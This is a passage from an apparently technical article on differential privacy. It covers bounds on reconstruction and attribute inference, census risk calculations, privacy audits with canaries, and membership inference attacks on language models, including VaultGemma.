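Hayes and colleagues also built an attack to test how close an attacker could come to the bound. The attacker has a shortlist of ten candidate images and all the noisy gradients from training, subtracts the gradients of the known records, and chooses the candidate whose own gradients best match the remainder. In one experiment, every training run had 100 steps and ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but batch sizes varied. When each step used about 1% of the data, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with a bound of about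 20%. When each step used 99%, it succeeded 32% of the time, compared with a bound of about 35%.

The attack shows that the bound is nearly tight in these cases, at least for an attacker who sees every gradient. The experiment also shows that mechanisms with the same (ε, δ) pair can have quite different reconstruction risks, because the pair fixes one point of the privacy profile, while reconstruction from a shortlist of ten depends on the error curve at 10%. The large batches behave almost like a plain Gaussian mechanism, and the earlier conversion table gives the same result for them. There, ε = 4 corresponds to μ = 0.92, and the Gaussian curve then allows a success rate of 36%.

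*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) calculates a lower limit on reconstruction error from the noise and sampling rate of every training run on a dataset, and from an estimate of how unpredictable the records are. A developer can also start with a target error and calculate the noise needed to meet it.

### One bound for all three attacks

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved that a single formula covers reconstruction, attribute inference and a version of singling out. If a mechanism satisfies f-DP, then

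success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

The proof has three steps. Take one possible value z of the target's record, and let E be the set of outputs that would lead the attacker to a successful guess if z were the truth. The f-DP guarantee applies to every set of outputs, so

Pr[output computed with z is in E] ≤ 1 − f(Pr[output computed without z is in E]).

This is the earlier limit on membership inference, applied to E.

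The next step averages both sides over the prior. The left side becomes the attacker's success rate. On the right, 1 − f is concave (it curves downwards), so the average of its values is at most its value at the average input. That average input is the attacker's average success against an output computed without the target's record.

Such an output contains nothing about the target, so any guess based on it is right with probability at most the baseline. Since 1 − f never decreases, replacing the average with the baseline cannot lower the limit, which completes the proof.

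The theorem needs no assumption about the attacker's method or computing power, and it holds whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding, removing or replacing a record. It does need a prior that reflects whatever the other records reveal about the target, because the attacker in this game knows all of them. If Anna's brother is in the data and has a hereditary disease, the disease's prevalence in the general population is too low a baseline for her.

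The success rate is also an average over the prior and the mechanism's noise. A few unlucky outputs may reveal much more than average, and people whose records are unlikely under the prior may be more exposed. Balle and colleagues discuss an earlier definition that required protection for every output, which Gaussian noise cannot provide.

For singling out, Kulynych and colleagues consider a different attacker, who knows every record but one and must name a predicate that matches the missing record and none of the known ones. The baseline is then at most w, the cap on the predicate's weight. The resulting bound stays informative for Gaussian noise with ε between 10 and 20, where Cohen and Nissim's bound does not limit the attacker's success. Part of the improvement comes from the change of attacker, because the original one may single out any of the n people. For that original attacker, the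 error curve gives only n · (1 − f(w)), which Kulynych and colleagues found no better in practice than the older bound, though they suspect that the derivation is loose. For now, the new result is more useful for an attack on a chosen person than for an attack on whoever is easiest to single out.

Taking the worst case over all baselines gives a limit on advantage that needs no prior:

success − baseline ≤ max over α of {1 − f(α) − α}.

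The right side is the maximum possible advantage in membership inference. A publisher who will not commit to a baseline therefore reports this same number with a different label.

### What tighter bounds gain

As with membership inference, a tighter bound allows less noise at the same risk limit. Kulynych and colleagues again fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify sentiment, this time allowing the output to raise an attacker's success by at most 15 percentage points at any baseline. The noise needed to meet that limit under the Rényi bound left the model 52% accurate, barely better than chance. Their own bound required about 20% less noise, and accuracy rose to 70%.

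The benefit depends on how sharply accuracy falls with noise. In a similar test with CIFAR-10 images and a limit of 25 points, accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%. In a simulated system for answering statistical questions, with a limit of 20 points at a baseline of 10%, the standard way of adding up ε allowed 5 questions and the new bound allowed 15.

Kulynych and colleagues' largest example is the 2020 United States census, for which the Census Bureau published noisy counts at eight geographical levels, from the whole country down to blocks. They calculated a worst-case advantage of 52 percentage points for the state level. The Rényi method gives 73 points, and the published pair of ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ gives more than 99.

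All three figures follow from the amount of noise. *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private* (Su, Su and Wang, 2024) models each level as ten queries with equal noise, with a variance of 5 for the states. If each person changes each query by 1, the ten queries together have μ = √(10/5), or about 1.41. The table shows what a Gaussian curve with that μ allows.

| Baseline | Highest success | Advantage in points | Success ÷ baseline |
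|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.06% | 1.05 | 106 |
| 0.1% | 4.7% | 4.6 | 47 |
| 1% | 18% | 17 | 18 |
| 10% | 55% | 45 | 5.5 |
| 24% | 76% | 52 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 92% | 42 | 1.8 |

The state level is the most revealing of the eight. The same calculation gives a worst-case advantage of 15 points for the national level and 6 for blocks. But each person's record contributes to every level, and an attacker can use all the levels at once. Combining the noise levels that Su and colleagues list gives μ = 2.7 and a worst-case advantage of about 82 points, which is more relevant than 52 for the census as a whole.

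Even the combined figure omits some exposure. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025) notes that the Bureau's guarantee covers only the main census products. It also notes that the guarantee applies to records after the Bureau has filled in missing answers, so it does not directly protect the responses people gave.

### A condition that affects one person in 10,000

Kulynych and colleagues also consider an attacker who wants to infer a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. The census asks nothing about health, so the disease stands for any rare attribute. They state that the state-level release raises this attacker's success by less than 0.001 percentage points. They do not derive this figure in any appendix, and under their main theorem the attacker's success can reach 1.06%, as in the first row of the table. That is an advantage of 1.05 percentage points, more than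 a thousand times the stated limit.

The stated figure, below 0.001, holds only if the baseline is 99.99% and the calculation uses a sharper bound from an appendix to the paper. The 99.99% baseline applies if the attacker has to answer yes or no, since the best blind strategy is then to answer "no" for everyone, and this is right 99.99% of the time. No attack can improve on that by more than 0.01 points, and the main theorem gives a limit just under 0.01. The sharper bound, which is for yes-or-no attributes, puts the gain below a millionth of a point. With the prevalence itself as the baseline, the right figure is 1.05 points.

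The near-zero gain also describes the risk to patients poorly, because always answering "no" identifies none of them. Suppose that a Gaussian curve with μ = 1.41 limits how well an attacker can tell people with the disease from people without it. An attacker who wrongly flags one healthy person in 10,000 could find 1.06% of the patients. Anyone flagged would have about a 1% chance of having the disease, up from 0.01%. An insurer might pay for such a list, even though most flags would be wrong and the attack would therefore be less accurate overall than answering "no" every time.

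Advantage in percentage points can hide a large relative increase in the same way. A rise from 50% to 51.05% and a rise from 0.01% to 1.06% are both 1.05 points, but the second multiplies the attacker's chance of success by 106. If a million people each had a random four-digit secret, blind guessing would find about 100 of the secrets, and the bound would allow about 10,600. The rescaled advantage that Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi use is also only about 1% for these secrets. If a publisher reports both the baseline and the highest possible success rate, readers can work out the difference and the ratio.

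### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is the weakest part of this approach because the publisher chooses it. Kulynych and colleagues describe two attackers who might try to learn patients' HIV status from a medical release. A "marketer" targets nobody in particular, so the prevalence in the population could serve as the baseline. A "journalist" first looks up a particular patient in public sources, so the baseline should reflect that patient's demographics. Kulynych and colleagues leave how to estimate these baselines to future work and warn that a baseline set too low can make a release look safer than it is.

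Under the privacy guarantee for the state-level census data, a publisher who assumes a baseline of 0.01% can report an advantage of about 1 percentage point. If real attackers have already narrowed the possibilities to ten, the advantage could be 45 points. A very high baseline can also make a release look safer than it is, as in the earlier example of answering "no" for everyone. Kulynych and colleagues ask for transparent processes and well-justified baselines. As a simple safeguard, publishers could also report the worst-case advantage, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about attackers.

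The general bound is also loose for attributes with only two values. For an attribute that half the population has, under a Gaussian guarantee of μ = 1 for replacing a record, the theorem allows 84% success, but no attacker can exceed 69%. An attacker can be right about 84% of the people who have the attribute only by being wrong about half of those who do not, which makes 67% overall. The theorem's proof treats each value separately, so the bound does not reflect this tradeoff. The sharper bound in the appendix does, and it gives 69%. Many sensitive attributes are yes-or-no facts, so publishers should use the sharper bound for them.

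Membership can also be the secret itself, as in a disease register or the cancer study that Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi mention. In such cases, the difficulty of reconstructing whole records doesn't justify a large ε.

Even where membership is public, the case for a larger ε depends on attackers remaining uncertain about the record. Balle and colleagues considered an attacker who has narrowed the record to two candidates and thinks one is e^ε times as likely as the other. They proved that if the output never improves this attacker's chance of naming the right one, for any pair of candidates, the mechanism must satisfy ε-differential privacy with δ = 0. Protecting people against attackers who already know that much is therefore as demanding as hiding membership.

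## View four: judge a release by attacks that can be run

The bounds so far mostly assume an attacker who knows nearly every record and, for a trained model, may also have watched every step of training. Few real attackers know that much, so some researchers want decisions about a release to be guided by attacks that someone could carry out. One approach is to prove limits for an attacker who knows less, and another is to run attacks and measure how often they succeed.

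### An attacker who knows the pool but not the members

In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why models with an ε of 7 or more resist known attacks, even though the theory allows an attacker to be right 99.9% of the time.

Their attacker knows a pool of 2n records, such as the customers of a health insurer, and knows that the publisher picked n of them at random. The attacker also knows the mechanism and has unlimited computing power, but cannot be sure that any particular record was picked. A mechanism M has practical membership privacy for a pool X if, for every record x in X and every set S of outputs,

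Pr[M(D) ∈ S | x ∈ D] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S | x ∉ D] + δ,

and if the same limit holds with "x ∈ D" and "x ∉ D" swapped. The formula resembles differential privacy, but its probabilities also cover the random choice of D. Each side is therefore an average over all the datasets that the attacker considers possible. When δ is zero, this attacker's guess about any record in the pool is right with probability at most 1/(1 + e^−ε), which is also the limit for a strong attacker under differential privacy.

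A mechanism that satisfies differential privacy with some ε and δ = 0 also has practical membership privacy with that ε. Lowy and colleagues show that the reverse is false, using a mechanism that adds no noise. The dataset contains three of the numbers from 0 to 5, and the mechanism publishes the remainder when their sum is divided by 6. An attacker who knows two of the numbers can work out the third, so the mechanism does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε.

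Suppose the published remainder is 1. Three datasets would produce it: {0, 2, 5}, {0, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 4}. Two of them contain 0, so an attacker who knows only the pool can be two-thirds sure that 0 is in the data. No other remainder reveals more about any number, so the mechanism has practical membership privacy with ε = ln 2, about 0.69. With six records instead of three, ε falls below 0.08.

In the same example, this protection fails if the attacker later learns from another source that 1 is not in the data. Only the two datasets containing 0 then remain, so 0 is certainly a member. Lowy and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's uncertainty may shrink as more information comes out, and that losses under their definition do not add up over releases as they do under differential privacy. They offer the definition as a way to understand ε and advise against using it as a substitute for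 differential privacy.

Their experiments simulate simple mechanisms and involve no trained models. In the first set, the exponential mechanism chooses among several candidate answers, favouring those that fit the data well. With six records from a pool of 12 and data from a standard normal distribution, a mechanism with ε = 28.5 had a practical value of about 2.14. Most of the reduction came from the data, because even a strong attacker faced an ε of only 5 for datasets drawn from this pool. The attacker's uncertainty about the other records accounted for the rest. Lowy and colleagues call the result a meaningful guarantee, but a value of 2.14 still allows an attacker to be right 89% of the time.

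Uncertainty mattered more when two records in the pool were extreme outliers. A mechanism with ε = 10 then had a practical value of 0.123, which limits the attacker to 53% accuracy. This attacker knows only the pool, and so cannot exploit knowing that an outlier is in the data, as a strong attacker can.

In the second set, Gaussian noise protected the average of 100 records. The practical value stayed below 0.9 even where the ε against a strong attacker was 10 on the same pool. These simulations used δ = 0.01, which is one divided by the number of records, although the usual advice is to stay far below that. The simulations make it plausible that a release with a large ε can still give good protection, but they do not establish how much protection a neural network gives. Neither this definition nor the random draw that Thudi and colleagues propose protects people for whom being in the pool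 is already sensitive.

### How an audit turns errors into a lower limit on epsilon

In a privacy audit, the auditor trains models with and without a chosen record, attacks them, and calculates the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success. This value is a lower limit on ε, while a mathematical proof gives an upper limit.

Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) report one such audit in *Adversary Instantiation*. They used DP-SGD with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ to train models on the CIFAR-10 pictures, with and without one extra picture from the same source. The attacker saw only a finished model's outputs and answered "member" if the model's error on the extra picture was low enough. Over 1,000 trials, the true positive rate was 1.7% and the false positive rate was 0.2%.

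The earlier formula for inferring ε from error rates gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR) = ln(0.01699 / 0.002) ≈ 2.14.

This would be a lower limit if the two rates were exact. But if each dataset had 1,000 trials, the rates come from only 17 correct flags and two false ones. Standard 95% confidence intervals allow a true positive rate as low as 0.99% and a false positive rate as high as 0.72%. Putting those values into the formula gives about 0.3, and Nasr and colleagues report 0.31.

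The audit therefore shows only that ε is at least 0.31, against a proven maximum of 4. Much of that gap comes from the small number of trials, so it isn't good evidence that the model leaks less than a tenth of what the proof allows. Even an attack that was right in all 1,000 trials would give a lower limit of only 5.60, so an audit of this size could never confirm an ε of 8. Running more trials takes a lot of computing, since each one means training another model, and this experiment already took 3,000 GPU-hours. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues reduce the number of trials needed by estimating the two error rates jointly. In their simulation of an attack with 60% accuracy, this method needed just over 500 samples to reach a precision that took the standard method about 1,500.

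### Stronger attackers come close to the proof

Nasr and colleagues ran this audit with six increasingly powerful attackers to find out which of the proof's assumptions matter. The weakest was the attacker described above. The second and third crafted a record designed to leave a trace in the model, and the third also saw every intermediate version of the model. The fourth could replace the crafted record at each step, and the fifth could insert a gradient directly.

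The sixth attacker also chose the rest of the dataset. Nasr and colleagues labelled every picture with whatever the untrained model already predicted, so the ordinary data gave the model nothing to learn. They also set the learning rate to zero, which stopped the added noise from accumulating in the weights. The attack showed that ε was at least 3.6, close to the proven upper limit of 4. These settings would not produce a useful model, but the result shows that a better proof alone cannot reduce the ε of DP-SGD much further. A much lower value would require a different algorithm or a restriction on the attacker.

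*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) then showed that an attacker does not need an artificial dataset. In the main test, the attacker inserted a gradient into ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and saw every update. With a proven ε of 8, the attack gave a lower limit on ε of 7.1 by one statistical method and 5.8 by a more cautious one. The 2021 team's gradient attack had given less than 1 with the same dataset and access.

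Most of this improvement came from better statistics. An audit that relies on a single (ε, δ) pair can underestimate ε even when the attack is the best possible. For Gaussian noise with ε = 1, the best possible attacker who accepts 23% false positives catches about 31% of members, and the usual formula turns those rates into an ε of only 0.3. Nasr and colleagues instead compared the error rates with the mechanism's trade-off curve, which let them infer the probability of rare outputs from common ones. In one test, this reduced the observations needed for a tight estimate from 100 million to 1,000. Each training step also supplied observations, so two training runs were enough.

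Attackers who see only the finished model still do much worse. In the same study, Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with a blank or mislabelled picture and 1,000 without it, all at ε = 8. The lower limit on ε was about 1.6 for the most accurate type of model on CIFAR-10, and much lower for other models and datasets. On random pictures with random labels, the attack found nothing. The table gives selected results from both studies, all for DP-SGD.

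| Audit | What the attacker could do | Proven ε | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021, CIFAR-10 | Add a random picture, see the final model's outputs | 4 | 0.31 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021, shopping records | Add one crafted record, see every version of the model | 2 | 0.25 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021, shopping records | Craft a new record at each step, see every version | 2 | 0.37 |
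| Nasr and colleagues, 2021, artificial data | Choose the whole dataset and insert gradients | 4 | 3.6 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023, CIFAR-10 | Insert a gradient, see every update | 8 | 5.8 to 7.1 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023, CIFAR-10 | Add a blank or mislabelled picture, see the final model | 8 | 1.6 |

The relevant row depends on how an organisation trains its model. In federated learning, many devices compute updates and send them to a central server. A malicious participant can insert gradients and may see the updates, so the strong attacker is realistic and the proven ε is close to the actual risk. The last row is more relevant to a hospital that trains a model in private and publishes only the result. For that row, Nasr and colleagues could not tell how much of the gap came from the attacker's limited view and how much from the random choice of training batches, which makes leaks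 harder to measure.

Audits are also good at finding programming errors. Nasr and colleagues tested faulty versions of DP-SGD that claimed ε = 1.27. When the code shortened the averaged gradient instead of each person's gradient, the audit's lower limit on ε rose above 35. They could also detect noise that was slightly too small, which made the true ε 1.57. In practice, a widely used code example once reused the same random seed when adding noise to different parts of a model. An audit that examines single steps will probably miss other errors, such as a biased choice of training batches.

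### Auditing with one training run

Even two training runs are too many for a model that costs millions of dollars to train. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) replaces repeated runs with many test records, called canaries, in a single run. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data, then trains the model once. The auditor next scores each canary by how strongly the trained model suggests that it was included. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

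If δ is negligible, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), as with randomised response. Steinke and colleagues proved that the total number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given number than if the mechanism had applied randomised response to each canary separately. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 guesses and 800 are right. A simple version of their bound allows for about 39 lucky guesses at 95% confidence. Subtracting these leaves a success rate of 76.1%, so ε is at least ln(0.761/0.239), or about 1.16.

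In their main experiment, an auditor with access to every intermediate version of a CIFAR-10 model obtained a lower limit of 1.8 on ε, compared with a proven value of 4. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. Nasr and colleagues reached 3.4 to 3.7 at ε = 4 by inserting gradients, so the method saves computation but gives a much weaker lower limit. *UniAud* (2025) finds that one-run methods lose power especially as the number of canaries grows, and traces part of the loss to dependencies between the audit records.

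Other recent work is aimed at recovering some of that power. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) covers a variant in which the auditor puts canaries into groups, includes one from each group, and guesses which one. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) focuses on canary design. It also describes how an auditor can use the guesses to estimate μ, which gives a tighter limit than estimating ε directly.

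All these audits need the trainer's cooperation, because someone has to choose at random which canaries go into the training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) avoids this requirement by auditing a model after its release, using records already known to be members or non-members. The paper compares earlier audits to randomised trials and its own method to an observational study. Members and non-members may differ for reasons unrelated to training, so the method must correct for those differences before attributing an attack's success to a leak.

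### Membership attacks on language models

Several studies of large language models reported attacks that distinguished members from non-members well, but they used text from after the model's training cut-off as non-members. An attack can succeed on such a test by recognising newer text. In tests without this flaw, the same kinds of attack often did little better than guessing.

Those attacks were also weak. In the strongest known attacks, the attacker trains reference models, some with a given text and some without it, to learn how a model's error on that text changes when the text is in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one such attack, the likelihood ratio attack, on a much larger scale than before. They trained more than 4,000 reference models similar to GPT-2,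 with 10 million to one billion parameters, on web text. For most tests they used 128 reference models and drew each training set at random from a pool twice its size. None of the models was trained with differential privacy.

Hayes and colleagues mainly report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For models that saw each text once, with the amount of text that standard scaling rules recommend, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models were not consistently more exposed, and the AUC for the billion-parameter model was only 0.553. Repetition clearly raised the AUC, which for a model with 44 million parameters was 0.620 after one pass over all the text and 0.744 after two passes over half as much.

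The AUC can also rise while the attack becomes less successful at very low false positive rates, where only the attacker's most confident guesses count. This happened during the second pass over the halved dataset, when the AUC rose from 0.628 to 0.744.

Hayes and colleagues also examined the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. If the attack ranked the whole pool of about 14 million texts, it caught about 10 in 100,000 members at a false positive rate of about 4 in 100,000. The ratio is 2.5, whereas a guarantee of ε = 2 allows up to 7.4. The attack's success would be compatible with a fairly strict guarantee, although these models had none. A weak attack result is therefore poor evidence that private training worked, because an unprotected model can produce the same result.

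The same 713 members were hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens (word fragments) of each text and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. An attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting the most exposed text. They found no correlation between how easily the attack identified a text as a member and how easily the model reproduced it, so a test for one kind of leak doesn't measure the other.

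### What Google's tests of VaultGemma add

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes Google's one-billion-parameter language model, which was trained with differential privacy throughout. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attacker can identify more than 0.74% of the sequences used in training, a limit that attack tests could not establish.

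The limit does not extend to whole documents. The Google team split long documents across sequences, and the training data could contain up to seven copies of the same document. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. If a short document has seven copies, each in a different sequence, the standard conversion gives a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ and ε = 14, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of 1.2 million.

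The team then tested for memorisation using the method in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers Google models trained without differential privacy. They took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and compared its continuation with the 50 tokens that followed in the original. They counted an exact match as exact memorisation and a continuation within 10% of the original as approximate memorisation. They detected neither kind in VaultGemma, but found some memorisation in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

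This result was nearly certain in advance for text that appears in only one sequence. The guarantee makes any particular continuation at most 7.4 times as likely as it would be without that sequence, apart from δ, and 50 unpredictable tokens would almost never appear by chance. The test is more informative about programming errors and repeated documents, which the guarantee covers poorly or not at all, but the team doesn't report a separate result for repeated text.

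Two things also complicate the comparison with other models. First, memorisation had already fallen without differential privacy. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports much lower rates than the first Gemma models, and Gemma 3 reduced them further. This matters less because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 recipe and data, and Gemma 2 still showed detectable memorisation. Second, and more importantly, VaultGemma is a weaker model, so some of the difference in memorisation may come from learning less overall. It answered 11% of the questions in a standard trivia test, compared with 40% for a Gemma 3 model of the same size.

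The test also measures extraction from a known prefix, which is a different leak from membership. Given what Hayes and colleagues found, passing this test does not show how well VaultGemma resists membership inference. The proven ε of 2 is better evidence of that resistance.

### What a failed attack proves

When the first attack in their 2021 study fell far short of the proven limit, Nasr and colleagues suggested that either the limit was too pessimistic or the attack was too weak. The second explanation proved correct for an attacker with every power that the proof assumes. A failed attack alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a better attack may exist that nobody has tried.

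The CIFAR-10 results show that such evidence can quickly become outdated. An organisation that relied on the 2021 gradient audit would have believed that training at ε = 8 gave an effective ε below 1 against an attacker who could insert gradients. Two years later the estimate was about 7, with no change in the training method. Anyone who kept a copy of a published model can attack it later, so the model has to withstand future attacks as well as current ones.

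Averages can also hide severe leaks about a few people. Suppose a model reveals the membership of ten people out of 10,000 with certainty and nothing about anyone else. An attacker who flags only those ten has an advantage of 0.1 percentage points, which looks harmless even though those ten people have no protection. Reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate makes such cases easier to notice, because guessing would achieve far less than 0.1% there. This still doesn't identify who is exposed, so an auditor has to test unusual records separately, which is one reason for using mislabelled pictures as canaries.

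In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-examined five defences whose designers had given up provable guarantees in the hope of better accuracy and relied on attack tests to show they worked. The original tests used weak attacks and did not measure the leak for the most vulnerable records. Aerni and colleagues found that these tests had underestimated the leak by a factor of about ten.

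Supporters of attack tests can answer that the proven limit is often no more useful. At ε = 8 it allows an attacker to be right 99.97% of the time, which gives a publisher no way to choose between two models. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues argue that someone with only this limit must either lose accuracy by adding more noise than necessary or guess how much protection a larger ε provides. The second finding of Aerni and colleagues, which only attacks could have revealed, supports this answer. Under their stronger tests, none of the five defences could compete with well-tuned DP-SGD, even though its ε was too large for the guarantee to mean anything.

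Their finding is also a good argument against replacing DP-SGD with a defence that has passed attack tests but has no proof. DP-SGD's noise can protect people even when ε is too large to prove it, and its privacy proof rules out some failures that no tester has thought of.

The two kinds of evidence work best as the ends of a range. If Gaussian trade-off curves describe both ends for the CIFAR-10 model with a proven ε of 8 and a lower limit of 1.6, the best attacker who sees only the final model catches between 0.4% and 8% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A publisher who wants that figure below 1% cannot tell from the audit whether the model qualifies. To guarantee it, the publisher would have to add enough noise to lower the proven ε to about 3.2.

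## What the bounds leave out

All the limits so far compare datasets that differ in one privacy unit. They describe Anna's risk only if that unit holds everything the data contains about her and other people's records reveal nothing more about her. Both conditions often fail, and when they do, the calculated attack probabilities can be far too low.

### One person, ten records

Suppose the hospital counts visits instead of patients and protects each visit with ε = 1 and δ = 0. Anna has made ten visits. Let D₀ be the dataset with all ten, D₁ the dataset with nine, and so on down to D₁₀, which has none. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so the definition applies ten times in a row:

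Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e² · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e¹⁰ · Pr[M(D₁₀) ∈ S].

A guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records, a property called group privacy. Anna has ten visits, each protected at ε = 1, so her own guarantee is ε = 10. Including her data can therefore change the probability of a published result by a factor of about 22,000, instead of 2.7. Laplace noise reaches this limit. Any published figure above the count that includes her visits multiplies the odds that she is in the data by e¹⁰. If she is in the data, half of all runs produce such a figure.

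A positive δ grows even faster. Each step multiplies the δ carried over from earlier steps by e^ε and adds another δ, so the total for k records is

δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

For ten records at ε = 1, this is about 12,800 times the original δ, which turns 10⁻⁵ into 0.13.

For Gaussian noise, the bound from the attacker's error curve is less extreme. A guarantee of ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ = 0.27 for one record, which becomes μ = 2.7 for a group of ten. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the highest possible true positive rate rises from 0.24% to about 35%. An audit that inserts single canaries would miss this increase because it measures the leak for only one record.

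A publisher who knows which records belong to whom can protect all of a person's records together. The hospital could count at most ten visits per patient and add ten times as much noise. This requires assigning each piece of information to one person, which is often impossible with text.

### Secrets in other people's messages

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts her friend Bob about her divorce. Bob replies with a question about custody of her children and later tells Charlie. Deleting everything Alice wrote would still leave two messages from Bob that reveal the divorce. Even a guarantee that covers all of a user's text would therefore protect Alice's messages but not necessarily her secret. Brown, Lee and colleagues also found a case in a published collection of emails from the energy company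 Enron, where an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. She did not work there, and withholding her own messages could not have protected her.

Group privacy can in principle cover a secret that appears in several people's text, but only if the number of people is known. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for over a year before publishing. If a model trained on their emails had ε = 1 for each journalist, the limit for the whole investigation would be ε = 300. Reducing that to 1 would require an ε of about 0.003 per journalist. Brown and colleagues argue that the number of people who share a piece of information, however large, doesn't make it safe to treat as public. Removing duplicate text doesn't solve the problem, since people refer to the same secret in different words. A privacy unit smaller than one person's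 data, such as VaultGemma's sequence of 1,024 tokens, leaves even more of that person's information outside the guarantee.

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that people explicitly intended for public use. The kε bound alone does not justify a recommendation this strong, because it is only an upper limit on the leak, and they accept that private training probably reduces the risk. But their standard for privacy is that information reaches only appropriate people in appropriate contexts, and a limit on how much an output depends on one record cannot guarantee that.

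### Membership attacks on dependent records

A guarantee that covers all of a person's data can still understate the risk if different people's records depend on one another. Humphries and colleagues tested this with a variation on the usual membership game. The data owner chooses one of several groups at random, such as the patients of one hospital, and trains a model only on that group. The attacker receives either a training record or a record from another group, but does not know which group the owner chose, so the record alone gives no information about membership.

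The limit on advantage that Humphries and colleagues proved for independent records doesn't hold in this game. Let z be the attacker's record and S the other n − 1 training records. If z is a member, the probability that training produces a particular model a is

Σ over S of Pr(S | z) · Pr[A(S + z) = a],

where A is the training algorithm. If z is not a member, another record z′ takes its place. Differential privacy limits the effect of swapping z for z′ to a factor of e^ε, as long as S stays the same. To turn this into a limit on the attacker, the proof also needs Pr(S | z) = Pr(S | z′), meaning that the other records are equally likely in both cases. In the new game they are not, because a different z points to a different hospital and therefore to different patients.

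The differential privacy theorem still holds, because it describes the algorithm's behaviour on each pair of neighbouring datasets. The failed assumption concerns where the data came from. In the most extreme case, all n training records are identical, so changing one means changing them all, and the limit becomes e^(nε). With 10,000 records, even ε = 0.01 gives a limit of e¹⁰⁰, which is too large to rule anything out.

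Humphries and colleagues ran existing attacks, which were not designed to exploit dependence, on small neural networks trained with differential privacy. In one experiment, they used a clustering program to split census records into two dissimilar groups, one for members and one for non-members. The attacks' advantage was close to 1 at ε = 1 and above, although the limit for independent records at ε = 1 is 0.46. In another experiment, the training set contained only women, while half of the non-members were men. Even with the gender column removed, the attack did about as well at ε = 0.01 as it did on a balanced training set without privacy protection. Less artificial divisions, such as heart patients from four hospitals, also raised the advantage significantly.

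These attacks can succeed by recognising the group a record comes from instead of the record itself. The same was true of the language-model tests that used newer text as non-members, where it counted as a flaw. Humphries and colleagues consider it realistic, because a hospital may well train a model only on its own patients. Their results show that the limit for independent data can fail in such a setting. They are weaker evidence that the model leaked Anna's own record, because the attack might equally flag a similar patient at the same hospital whose record the model never used.

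### No free lunch

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala had already made a more general argument in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011). A useful release must let readers tell some datasets apart, and an attacker may know something that links that difference to Anna. Suppose a disease spreads so easily within households that if Anna has it, her four relatives do too. The hospital's count is then 12 if she is ill and 7 if she is well. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, the published figure can multiply the odds that she is ill by e⁵, or about 148.

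Here, an attacker who knows only how the disease spreads learns more from the count than one who knows every other record. The second attacker already knows the relatives' diagnoses, so the count can multiply the odds by at most 2.7. In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) therefore call "strong adversary", the usual name for this second attacker, misleading.

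Kifer and Machanavajjhala asked whether a release hides all evidence that a person took part. They argued that a single record contains all of that evidence only if records are independent. In their social network example, Bob joins and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become connected. Deleting Bob's account and his own connections leaves the connection between Alice and Charlie, which is evidence that Bob took part.

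A definition can avoid this assumption by requiring every pair of datasets to produce similar outputs, even pairs with no records in common. Kifer and Machanavajjhala called this free-lunch privacy, and *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) confirms that it limits the leak about each entry whatever the distribution of the data. But if a hospital with 1,000 patients published a count of cases, the noise would have to hide the difference between 0 and 1,000, which would make the count useless.

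### Pufferfish and repeated releases

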